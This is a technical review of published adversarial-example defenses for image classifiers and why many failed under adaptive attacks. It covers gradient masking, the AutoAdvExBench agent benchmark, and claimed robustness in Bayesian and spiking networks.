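All of this could make the true rate lower than the studies suggest, but it could also be higher, because most defenses have never faced a serious outside attack. Some may remain unbroken only because nobody has attacked them. Carlini estimates that hundreds of people, if not thousands, could break defenses of this sort, and he is baffled that so few try.

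### What random samples would show

Nine or thirteen defenses would be a small sample even if the sampling were perfect. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates reasonably compatible with a result. In the exact version used here, a rate is below the interval if it would produce a result at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, and above the interval if it would produce a result at least as low less than 2.5% of the time.

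Suppose the true rate is 40%. The chance of seeing seven or more failures among nine random defenses is then

36 · 0.4⁷ · 0.6² + 9 · 0.4⁸ · 0.6 + 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.025

so 40% is the lower end of the interval for 7 of 9. The same calculation from the other side gives an upper end of 97%. The field could have been anywhere from somewhat better than even to almost entirely broken.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all 13 defenses fail is p¹³. This equals 0.025 when p is about 0.75, so the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 75% to 100%. The interval is 69% to 100% for the ten detectors and 66% to 100% for the nine test-time defenses.

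These intervals only allow for chance, which matters less here than the choice of targets. In a hypothetical field of 200 defenses, half are breakable. Suspicious results appear in 80 of the 100 papers on breakable defenses and in 10 of the 100 papers on sound ones. If an attacker draws only from the 90 suspicious papers, 89% of the defenses are breakable, and the chance of breaking 13 out of 13 is about one in five, compared with less than one in 8,000 for random draws from the whole field. After 13 breaks in 13 attempts, the attacker would report an interval of 75% to 100%, well above the true rate of 50%.

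More data of the same kind would not remove these biases. Pooling the four studies gives 39 of 41 defenses broken and an interval of about 84% to 99%, which looks much more precise but is biased in the same ways. The calculation also assumes that the results are independent, but the ten detectors came from only seven papers, three of the studies share an author, and Tramèr and colleagues later found that some of the thirteen defenses they tested fail in similar ways.

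### A wider sample

*AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents break defenses, starts from a much larger pool. Its designers wanted as many working defenses as they could find, so they began with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint archive over ten years. Automatic filters, the last of them a language model, reduced these to 1,652 papers that might propose a defense. The designers removed those without public code, then selected by hand 211 that were certainly defenses and differed enough from one another. They could not get most of these to run after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions, and 46 papers remained (the published list names two of them twice). Some papers had more than one implementation, so the benchmark contained 51 implementations.

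In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return versions of the pictures altered within the usual limits. A defense counts as broken if accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack. The best single agent broke 21% of the implementations in the paper's first version, from March 2025, and the best combination of agents broke 37% in the final version, from July.

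The sample is broader than the earlier ones, but it isn't random. Nearly four in five of the 211 defenses are missing because they would not run, and nobody knows whether those were better or worse than the rest. At least 17 of the 46 papers also appeared in one of the studies by Athalye, Tramèr or Croce and their colleagues.

The 37% figure is not an upper bound on the share of breakable defenses, because in the March results agents failed on several that people had already broken. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the error-correcting code's accuracy under attack to below 5%, but the best agent left it at 63%. Zhang and colleagues had reduced accuracy for "ensemble everything everywhere" to 11% in their own tests, but the best agent left it at 84%.

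Many of these failures came from trouble getting the code to work, not from the robustness of the defenses. The strongest agent in March got only 31 of the 51 implementations running in a usable form and computed gradients for 22. It broke 11, half of those it could properly attack. No agent broke any of the 16 implementations written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. The agents did far better on 24 defenses that Google researchers had rewritten in clean, simple code as teaching exercises, and the best combination broke 87% of those.

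The share of false claims could also be lower than 37%. A paper may correctly report that its model has 90% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 40% under attack. Under the benchmark's rule, an agent that confirms the 40% has still "broken" the defense. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings for them, and that a successful attack is not conclusive evidence against the method.

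Some of the agents' failures, however, probably reflect real robustness. The collection includes several adversarially trained models. On one of these, TRADES, the best agent's attack left the model with 57% accuracy, and a more thorough attack might have lowered that by only a few points.

The figure rose from 21% to 37% within a few months, which is perhaps the best reason to treat it as a measure of the attackers' skill. It is also out of date. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and no results for 2026 models seem to be available. Today's agents would very likely score higher. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised attacks on language models, the best of which beat all earlier automated methods.

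### Defenses and explanations

All of these figures count defenses. None of the studies includes a count of how many of the accompanying explanations survived, and no such count seems to exist elsewhere.

Attackers can often ignore the explanation of why a defense works. One of the thirteen papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined contained extensive theory and proofs, and they noted that evaluating a defense doesn't always require following such theory. For another, they found it more useful to understand what the code did than the paper's theoretical or intuitive account. In early experiments, the AI agents did no better with the paper and code than with the code alone, but this was because they got stuck before the paper's description could have helped.

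An explanation such as "robust because of X" fails whenever the robustness does, so the number of broken defenses is also evidence about explanations. Counting failed explanations would give a different result, though, because an explanation can be wrong even when the defense keeps some of its accuracy. Five of the nine test-time defenses kept between 44% and 67% accuracy under attack. Their robustness was real, but it did not come from the test-time step, which in none of the five improved on the accuracy of the underlying model. One defense, for example, fell only from a reported 65.7% to 61.0%, but its underlying model had 63.0% without it.

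## What became of the explanations behind the broken defenses?

Nobody has counted failed explanations, so they have to be examined one by one. The table below sorts the explanations for nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues or Tramèr and colleagues attacked into the four outcomes from the blur-filter example. In five of the nine, the mechanism the designers described was real, but the defense failed anyway.

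The coding follows three rules:

- The stated reason comes from the defense's own paper or, for the last four defenses, from Tramèr and colleagues' account of it.
- A defense counts as robust if it kept more than 10% accuracy under the new attack, since guessing among ten classes would achieve 10%.
- A mechanism counts as real if the evidence supports it, even if that evidence covers only the attacks that the designers tried. It counts as absent if later results contradict it or trace the apparent robustness to something else.

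| Defense | Stated reason | Accuracy under attack, claimed → re-tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | Attacks make pictures improbable, and small corrections undo this | 46% → 9% | Not robust, mechanism real |
| Defense-GAN | Adversarial pictures lie far from anything a generator can produce | At least 70% → 55% | Robust for another reason |
| Random resizing and padding | The attacker doesn't know which transformation the model will apply | 32.8% → 0% | Not robust, mechanism real |
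| Image transformations | The cleaning steps are random and hard to differentiate | Over 60% → 0% | Not robust, mechanism real |
| k-winners-take-all | Jumps in the network's output make gradients useless | 13.1% → 0% | Not robust, mechanism real |
| Error-correcting codes | Networks trained on different tasks rarely fail together | 57% → under 5% | Not robust, mechanism absent |
| The Odds are Odd | Adversarial pictures are less stable under noise | 71.4% detected → 0% detected | Not robust, mechanism real |
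| Mixup inference | Blending in other pictures weakens the attacker's changes | 57% → 43.9% | Robust for another reason |
| ME-Net | Training on pictures with missing pixels makes a network less sensitive | 35% → 15% | Robust for the stated reason, but far less than claimed |

Other rules would also be reasonable. ME-Net would count as a failure under a threshold of 20%, and PixelDefend would no longer count as one under a threshold of 5%. The third rule favors the designers, because if a mechanism had to work against every attack within the threat model, all five of the "real" ones would count as absent. The proportions are also weak evidence about defenses in general, because these nine are cases in which the attackers reported something about why the defense failed.

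### "Adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold"

Most possible grids of pixels look like static. The few that look like photographs make up the data manifold. A classifier is trained only on these pictures, so one plausible explanation of attacks is that they work by moving pictures off the manifold. If so, moving the pictures back would restore the right answer.

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested the first half of this idea with PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and can therefore assign a probability to a whole picture. It typically rated adversarial pictures several orders of magnitude less probable than ordinary ones. The defense replaces each pixel value in turn with the most probable one within 16 levels of it (out of 256). This "purification" made the pictures more probable again, and for two of the attacks the purified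 pictures were barely distinguishable from ordinary ones.

The evidence for these two steps is good. But the explanation also needs a third step, that the classifier is right about probable pictures, and Song and colleagues only expected this to be true. In one of their own controls, random noise of up to 8 levels per value also made pictures improbable, yet an ordinary network still classified 87% of them correctly, compared with 0% under an iterative attack of the same size. Improbability alone therefore does not make a picture adversarial, which suggests that the explanation was incomplete. Song and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to a bias that many neural networks share.

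PixelDefend also describes an attempt to attack the purifier and the classifier together. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours the attack had produced 100 pictures identical to the originals. The paper gives three reasons to believe that adversarial examples for the combined system are "hard to find in general": this attack failed, PixelCNN's probabilities are difficult to optimize by gradient descent, and the two networks were trained separately, so changes that fool one are less likely to fool the other. The first two reasons concern the difficulty of finding such examples, much of which BPDA removed, and only the third bears on whether they exist. Athalye and colleagues also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

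Defense-GAN applies the same idea with a generator in place of PixelCNN. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) argued theoretically that an ideally trained generator can reproduce ordinary pictures almost exactly, which implies that the defense should do little harm when nobody is attacking. They only hypothesized that it also removes an attacker's changes, and their theory does not rule out that the generator can produce pictures the classifier gets wrong.

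Athalye and colleagues used a reparameterization attack to find adversarial images that lie exactly on the manifold as Defense-GAN defines it. This is stronger evidence against the explanation than the attack on PixelDefend, because even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would misclassify these images. The real version avoids this only because its search is imperfect, so much of its remaining 55% accuracy may come from a flaw in the defense, and a better search could make it less robust. The true accuracy may also be below 55%, since a stronger attack than BPDA might exist.

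The Odds are Odd adds noise to a picture and checks how much the classifier's scores change, on the assumption that adversarial pictures are less stable. This assumption held for the pictures that standard attacks produce, but not for adversarial pictures in general. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can push the picture back. PGD goes further past the boundary, but its pictures get abnormally high confidence, which the test also catches. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack to give adversarial pictures scores like those of an ordinary picture from another class. The simpler version of the detector caught 17% of these pictures, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

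The other method measures local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how a picture's distances to its neighbors are distributed. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial pictures that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. They made no attempt to evade the detector, yet it accepted 97% of these pictures, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. They asked whether the unusual dimensionality was a property of all adversarial examples or only a by-product of certain attacks. The same question applies to PixelDefend, where the low probabilities were measured on a handful of standard attacks.

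### "The attacker cannot predict the randomness"

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, gave two reasons why random resizing and padding should defend against attacks. Iterative attacks fit their changes closely to one network, so a small shift of the image may make those changes ineffective. The attacker also doesn't know which shift the defense will apply.

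Their experiments supported the first reason. An iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced one undefended network's accuracy to 0%, but the randomized version classified 96.9% of the same pictures correctly. In a smaller test, padding could place the picture in only four positions, one pixel apart. They made adversarial pictures that fooled the network in three of the positions and then tried the fourth, where accuracy was still 70.2%. These perturbations were fragile, but Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds, and a perturbation that barely succeeds is likely to fail when the picture shifts.

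Their results also showed how an attacker could do better. When the attack took one pattern of resizing and padding into account, accuracy was 97.4%. With 21 of the 12,528 possible patterns, less than 0.2%, it was 62.9%. The reported 32.8% came from a one-step attack, which had done better than both iterative ones. This resembles the first of the five warning signs, but the comparison is not quite fair because the one-step attack could make larger changes. Xie and colleagues took the difference as evidence that their method worked especially well against iterative attacks.

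The pictures that later defeated the defense were made with EOT and had to fool it in ten runs out of ten. A picture that worked on 90% of patterns would pass that test only about 35% of the time, so these pictures must have worked on nearly all patterns. The stated reason for the defense, that an attacker couldn't predict the pattern, was true but gave no protection, because the attacker didn't need to predict it.

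The method did very well against attacks that were not designed for it. It came second in a 2017 contest, according to the organizers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Combined with an adversarially trained network, it correctly classified 92.4% of the pictures from 156 attacks. The same kind of network alone scored 77.3%. For the contest, Xie and colleagues averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns per picture, which makes the output much less random, so unpredictability is unlikely to have been the main reason for the high score.

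In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues studied five ways to clean pictures. The two strongest use randomness. The first, total variance minimization, keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the simplest picture consistent with them. The second, image quilting, replaces every small patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from clean photographs. Guo and colleagues attributed the methods' strength to their "non-differentiable nature" and "inherent randomness", and thought the randomness was particularly important.

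They also argued that a quilted picture contains only pixels the attacker never touched. This is true, but quilting picks from the clean patches closest to those in the input, so an attacker who changes the input can still influence which patches are chosen. Athalye and colleagues defeated these methods using only the smallest perturbation size in the original paper, so a picture made entirely of clean patches can evidently still be adversarial.

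Guo and colleagues also compared their methods with adversarial training, and considered it a weakness that an adversarially trained network is differentiable and therefore open to gradient attacks. Differentiability also makes the network easier to test. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training survived the attacks in the same study that broke the two hard-to-differentiate methods. If researchers explain a defense only by why it is difficult to attack, they may come to prefer defenses that are hard to test.

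### "The design leaves no useful gradient"

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) masked gradients on purpose in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, whereas most other designers whose defenses masked gradients did so by accident, or at least denied that it mattered. The paper's function keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer's two outputs are 3.00 and 2.99, the function passes on 3.00 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture then raises the second output to 3.01, the function passes on 0 and 3.01 instead. Jumps like this occur throughout the network, so a gradient computed at one point is a poor guide to how the network behaves a short distance away.

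They reported that this made networks more robust under white-box attack, and gave a theoretical analysis of why the jumps prevent a gradient-based search but do little harm to training. The first part of the analysis seems correct. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD with 400 steps instead of the original 40, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Changing the input by less than 0.1% could make the loss jump to a new level.

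The attack estimated the overall slope, ignoring individual jumps, by averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations of the picture at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for an ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone keeps over 40% with the same architecture, so adding the function removed nearly all of the benefit of that training. Thermometer encoding had also weakened adversarial training, but by less.

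Xiao and colleagues ran a test that did not depend on the network's gradients, in which they made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy and transferred them to the network. But according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so they usually can't refute a claimed robust accuracy of about 50% or lower. The test could therefore hardly have refuted the two claims here, which were 13.1% and 50.0%.

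This explanation was perhaps the most accurate of the nine about its mechanism. But it explained why certain attacks fail, and those attacks can fail even on a model with no robustness.

### Error-correcting codes

In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami (2019) borrowed an idea from telecommunications, where redundant bits let a receiver repair a damaged message. Each class gets a codeword of 0s and 1s, and a separate network predicts each bit. The system answers with the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions. If any two codewords differ in at least five places, an attacker has to flip at least three bits to change the answer. Each network also learns a different split of the classes, which should make it harder to fool several at once.

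Verma and Swami cited the decline in the defense's accuracy at larger limits as evidence of "genuine robustness" without gradient masking. Accuracy should decline as the limit grows, but at a limit of 0.5 it should reach about 10%, the level of guessing, because the attacker can turn every picture uniform gray. The defense still had nearly 40% accuracy at that limit, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples for close to 30 of every 100 pictures, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

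Tramèr and colleagues suspected the way the code combined the networks' outputs. The code applied a sigmoid, which maps each output to a value between 0 and 1, then took a logarithm and normalized the results. The attack then took another logarithm. This sequence is numerically unstable. In single-precision arithmetic, for example, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, where its computed slope is zero. Accuracy fell below 20% when they removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used a more stable loss. It fell below 5% when they then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts each.

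The table therefore lists the mechanism as absent, but this is one of its less certain entries because nobody measured how often the networks failed together before and after the repair, and the codes might have helped a little. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) later examined why the earlier versions had limited robustness and reported that such ensembles resist adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles do, so the idea may have had merit even though the original evidence for it was weak.

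### Robustness from another part of the system

Mixup inference blends the input, weighted at 60%, with other pictures and averages the network's outputs over several blends. This shrinks the attacker's changes to 60% of their size. The designers also expected blending to move the input away from the region where those changes are harmful. Their own adaptive attack left about 57% accuracy, but it averaged the results of separate attacks that had each failed. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the blending step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The underlying network, which had undergone a form of adversarial training, already had 42.5% accuracy without blending. More attack steps might have removed the remaining difference of 1.4 percentage points.

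ME-Net is the only one of the nine whose explanation gained some support from the attack. It deletes random pixels, reconstructs the picture with a technique for filling in missing data, and trains the network on the results. The new attack reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. While checking their code for bugs, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the network without the preprocessing and were surprised that they could not get its accuracy below 10%, since an ordinarily trained network would fall to zero. They wrote that this "gives credence" to the designers' intuition that training on reconstructed pictures makes a network's internal features somewhat more robust.

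They also found that the reconstruction step did almost nothing, since its output was roughly the same as the picture with the missing pixels. One part of the stated mechanism was absent, though another part seems to have had a small effect. The attackers learned this only because they tested the parts separately, which they did for few of the other defenses. They did not determine why the training helps or whether a stronger attack would erase the effect.

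### Why the same mistake persists

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) discussed the thirteen defenses he had just helped to break. He was most worried by how their designers dealt with gradient masking. They knew about the problem and argued at length that it did not explain their results, but Carlini wrote that it did "in all cases."

In the study that the post accompanies, the reasons defenses had seemed robust are more varied than this suggests. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in one ensemble defense that would encourage masking. The original attack had stopped after only ten small steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeated runs with a second kind of attack reduced it to zero. Another defense, made of adversarially trained detectors, had seemed robust mainly because the original attack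 used a poorly chosen objective. Carlini's remark is therefore best read as applying to papers that explicitly denied masking, as the one on error-correcting codes did.

Carlini gives three reasons why bad evaluations keep appearing. The first is that good evaluations are hard to do, especially for people who come from machine learning and have not learned to think like an attacker.

The second is a shortage of qualified reviewers. Each of the leading conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred papers on defenses, so a few inevitably went to reviewers who had no experience attacking them. NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the error-correcting paper, published a review that praises the paper's "very promising results" and asks for a correction to a mathematical bound, but doesn't mention the 40% accuracy at a distortion of 0.5.

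Third, nobody rewards researchers for breaking their own work. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then defeats it has a negative result that is hard to publish. Carlini doesn't think people evaluate their defenses badly on purpose, but time is limited, and a stronger attack can only make the outcome worse for them.

A plausible explanation probably makes the problem worse, because it gives researchers a reason to take a failed attack as evidence of robustness. Song and colleagues ran an attack that returned its inputs unchanged, which would normally suggest that the attack was broken. Because they already had a theory of why adversarial examples should be rare, they could count the failure as support for it. To their credit, they reported the result, promised to release their code and invited others to attack the defense.

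### What the designers can still say

Some of these defenses may be useful against weaker attackers. Guo and colleagues tested theirs mainly in what they called a gray-box setting, where the attacker has the network's weights but doesn't know that the system cleans its inputs. Their best defense stopped 60% of strong attacks in that setting, and the later white-box attack doesn't contradict that figure. After corresponding with the designers, Athalye and colleagues noted that the defense may be stronger if the attacker lacks full details of the quilting process.

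But Guo and colleagues claimed more than this. They set out to build defenses that remain effective when the attacker has information about them, and they criticized other methods for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, which a secret cleaning step also violates. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and query the model.

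Carlini wants more papers with narrow claims. He says that good ones exist but conferences reject them because reviewers expect high accuracy under every threat model. Basically any paper that claims such accuracy, he says, is wrong. If he is right, the conferences select for overstated explanations too. A narrow claim such as "Random resizing defeats attacks fitted to a single version of the network" would have been correct and fairly useful in 2017, and the contest results would have supported it.

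Tramèr and colleagues think that some versions of the techniques they broke may improve robustness, although showing this would take a strong adaptive evaluation. They think the implementation weakened at least one defense, a detector by Hu and colleagues that estimates how close a picture is to a class boundary by counting the steps an attack needs to cross it. The detector's attack used raw gradients instead of only their signs, so step sizes could vary by several orders of magnitude, which made the count a poor measure of distance. Hu and colleagues said they had used raw gradients intentionally. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the detector's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, but they believe it would probably have worked better with standard steps, and they left that version for readers to test.

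## Are some architectures robust by nature?

The designers in the previous section each added a defense to a network and explained why it should work. Other researchers argue that certain kinds of network resist attacks without an added defense. These claims are harder to test, because attack software written for ordinary networks may not work properly on unusual ones.

### Bayesian averaging

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set. This distribution, the posterior, favors weights that fit the training data and agree with prior assumptions. To classify a picture, the network draws many sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predictions. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most accurate approximation but is too slow for large networks, so most researchers use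 variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gave a theoretical reason why this averaging should stop attacks. Its three-step argument assumes an idealized case with unlimited training data, a very large and fully trained network, and the true posterior.

1. Every network drawn from the posterior has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. Moving along the manifold therefore can't raise the loss, and the gradient can only point away from it.
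2. The training data don't constrain what a network does off the manifold. For each network with some gradient pointing away, there is another that gives the same answers on all the data and has the opposite gradient.
3. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior they are equally probable and their gradients cancel.

The average gradient is then zero at almost every point x on the manifold:

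E[∇ₓ L(x, w)] = 0, averaging over weights w drawn from the posterior

Carbone and colleagues concluded that Bayesian networks in this limit are "provably immune to gradient-based adversarial attacks". That could mean that no adversarial examples exist, or only that gradient attacks can't find them.

Suppose the data have two coordinates and the second, x₂, is always zero. Two networks compute x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂. Both fit the data perfectly, but an attacker who raises x₂ to 0.1 moves either output by 0.3. Their average is x₁, which doesn't depend on x₂, so averaging removes a real weakness. If both networks also include a 40x₂² term, they still fit the data, but raising x₂ to 0.1 now raises their average by 0.4. A one-step attack from the original point fails because the average's slope in x₂ is zero there. PGD with a random start might begin at x₂ = 0.01, where the slope is 0.8, and would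 succeed.

The theorem allows both cases because it covers only the slope at points on the manifold. A full posterior would also contain networks that curve the other way, so the curvature might cancel too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the same group's extended version, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks. They also describe the earlier paper's main result as a conjecture, which they prove for infinitely wide networks when the manifold is flat (a linear subspace). Even then, the cancellation holds only on average across the posterior, and each network in it can still be vulnerable.

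Some good evidence supports the mechanism itself. Bortolussi and colleagues trained small networks on points along a line in a plane and measured the slope at right angles to the line. With 512 neurons, the slope averaged 0.013 for one of the HMC networks and 0.123 for an ordinary network.

### Evidence that random noise contradicted

Carbone and colleagues also attacked Bayesian networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), changing each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random.

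| Network | Accuracy under random noise | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either attack, which is one of the five warning signs of gradient masking. Carbone and colleagues took this to confirm their theory, since vanishing gradients should make gradient attacks useless. The result fits the theory, but it also shows that the first network's robust accuracy is at most 85%, not 97%, because the noise stayed within the attacker's limit.

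Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that doesn't use the network's own gradients, because it had worked on networks with hidden gradients. It too was much less effective on Bayesian networks than on ordinary ones. But ZOO, like SPSA, estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, so it would also fail if the gradient really were close to zero.

### The re-examination

By 2024, several papers treated the robustness of Bayesian neural networks as well known. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner et al., 2024) re-examined the papers that supported this belief, had public code and had not yet been refuted, and found errors in all of them.

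The most common error was a double softmax. A softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Standard attack software expects raw scores and applies a softmax itself, but a Bayesian network outputs averaged probabilities, so the softmax ran twice. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a 100% certain prediction into 23%, with 8.5% for each of the other classes. The attack then works with probabilities much flatter than the network's own.

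A second error was to average the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 1% and another gives it 99%. Averaging the gradients puts 99 times as much weight on the score of the first network, which the attack has already fooled. Using the loss on the averaged prediction weights the two equally. In the code of Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues, very large scores also caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many pictures. So at least some of the vanishing gradients in the image experiments came from limited numerical precision rather than Bayesian averaging.

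After the corrections, accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD was 2.2% for HMC, compared with a reported 97.0%, and 0.07% for variational inference, compared with 93.8%. This comparison is not quite fair because the original figures are for a perturbation limit of 0.1, while Feng and colleagues apparently used 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST. Both groups used 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST. Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6% for HMC under PGD, while a different HMC network that Feng and colleagues trained kept 6.7%. Feng and colleagues also tried a range of smaller limits and saw no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks.

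The other two papers had further problems. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021) added a term to the training objective to make Bayesian networks more robust. They ran the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on a single network drawn at random, with a step size of at least 10,000 although the perturbation limit was 0.16, so each step pushed the pixels to the edge of the allowed range. Correcting this lowered accuracy under attack from 11.4% to 4.2%.

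Smith and Gal (2018) reported that a Bayesian network's uncertainty helps to detect adversarial pictures of cats and dogs. Their code clipped the noisy comparison pictures to values between 0 and 1, although pixel values ran up to 255, which erased most of the pictures' content. It also left the batch-normalization layers in training mode, so the detector could use statistics of the whole batch of pictures. With these errors fixed, detection was no better than chance.

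Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks with four methods and tested them on three tasks:

- Classification under 40-step PGD.
- Detection of adversarial pictures, where the network should reject the ones it is most uncertain about. Half of the test pictures are adversarial. The score is the accuracy on the pictures that remain, averaged over all rejection rates. A perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that always rejects the wrong pictures 12.5%.
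- Detection of pictures from the wrong data set, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. The scoring is the same, but the attacker alters the clothing to make the network more certain about it.

| Method (MNIST, limit 0.3) | Classification | Adversarial detection | Wrong-data detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 60.2% | 47.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| Variational, over weights | 0.6% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
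| Variational, over functions | 0.6% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary network | 1.1% | not tested | not tested |

The attacks were simple. To test detection, PGD was run for 40 steps to fool the classifier, then for another 40 to lower its uncertainty. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, with accuracies of 4% to 5% for both Bayesian and ordinary networks.

Feng and colleagues write that every method failed at detection, but HMC did somewhat better than chance on MNIST, at 60.2%. It also had the best score for wrong-data detection, though that score was below chance. A more accurate posterior may therefore make the uncertainty estimates harder to attack, even though it does not help classification. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, so it is hard to know whether this would hold for larger networks.

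Feng and colleagues accept the theory in the infinite limit but say it does not seem to support what people had observed in practice. In terms of the four outcomes, the networks are not robust, and the mechanism is probably real but weaker than the original image experiments suggested.

In newer work, researchers mostly no longer expect Bayesian networks to be robust on their own. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains them on attacked data and tests them with several attacks, including Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) develops further attacks, some aimed at the uncertainty estimates.

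### Spiking networks and sparse gradients

Spiking neural networks imitate the way nerve cells communicate. Each neuron has a membrane potential, which rises with its input and leaks away over time. When the potential passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. If half of the potential leaks away at each step, the threshold is 1, and the input is 0.6 per step, the potential goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, and the neuron spikes on the third step. With an input of 0.59 it still spikes on the third step, but with 0.57 the potential reaches only 0.9975, so the neuron does not spike on that step.

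A spike is a step function, so researchers train spiking networks with the same trick as BPDA. They replace the true slope with a surrogate gradient, a smooth bump that is highest at the threshold, and attackers do the same.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026) reports that SEW-ResNet, a family of spiking networks, is robust without any defense. Under 7-step PGD at 8/255, the paper's best network kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 22.7% for an adversarially trained spiking network. Not all spiking networks are this robust. On CIFAR-100, SEW-ResNet34 kept 13.3% accuracy, while Spiking-ResNet34, a different design, kept only 1.6%.

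Their explanation is that SEW-ResNet has sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero. Much of this sparsity comes from max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the other values get a gradient of zero. When they switched to average pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole window, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.6% to 33.3%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 73.3% to 75.3%.

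Sparse gradients can be a sign of real robustness. In the linear model from the first section, the attacker could raise the sum by about 9.6. If 70% of the weights become zero and the rest stay the same, that falls to 2.9.

But networks aren't linear over the whole range that an attacker can reach. Suppose a max-pooling window contains 0.90 and 0.10, and the attacker can shift each value by 0.03. The smaller value has a gradient of zero, and no allowed change to it would affect the output. If the window contains 0.50 and 0.49 instead, the smaller value still has a gradient of zero, but raising it by 0.03 makes it the largest and changes the output. The gradient alone therefore doesn't show whether an attacker can change the output through the smaller value.

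Luu and Luu tried to rule out masking by checking that gradient size stayed stable. This excludes vanishing gradients, but both windows would pass the check. They acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their results, and suggest that networks with very sparse gradients need stronger attacks. Their networks also receive each pixel as a series of spikes, each weighted half as much as the one before, much like binary digits. Thermometer encoding also used digits, so a gradient could be lost at this step too.

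Their pooling experiment has the same flaw as removing the blur filter because it changes both the network and the attack. A better test would keep the trained network fixed and change only the attack. Pooling has no weights, so an attacker can run BPDA for several hundred steps, using average pooling's gradient in place of max pooling's. If accuracy stays near 40%, the sparsity probably reflects real robustness. If accuracy collapses, the sparse gradients were keeping the original attack from finding adversarial examples.

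Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, ran a similar test on other spiking networks. Ordinary training sends errors backward through the network's own weights. Some local learning methods, which are more brain-like, send them through fixed random matrices instead. Networks trained this way looked unusually robust, but the attacks had used the same random matrices to compute their gradients. The attack got steadily weaker as Lin and Sengupta replaced more of the real weights with random ones on the backward pass.

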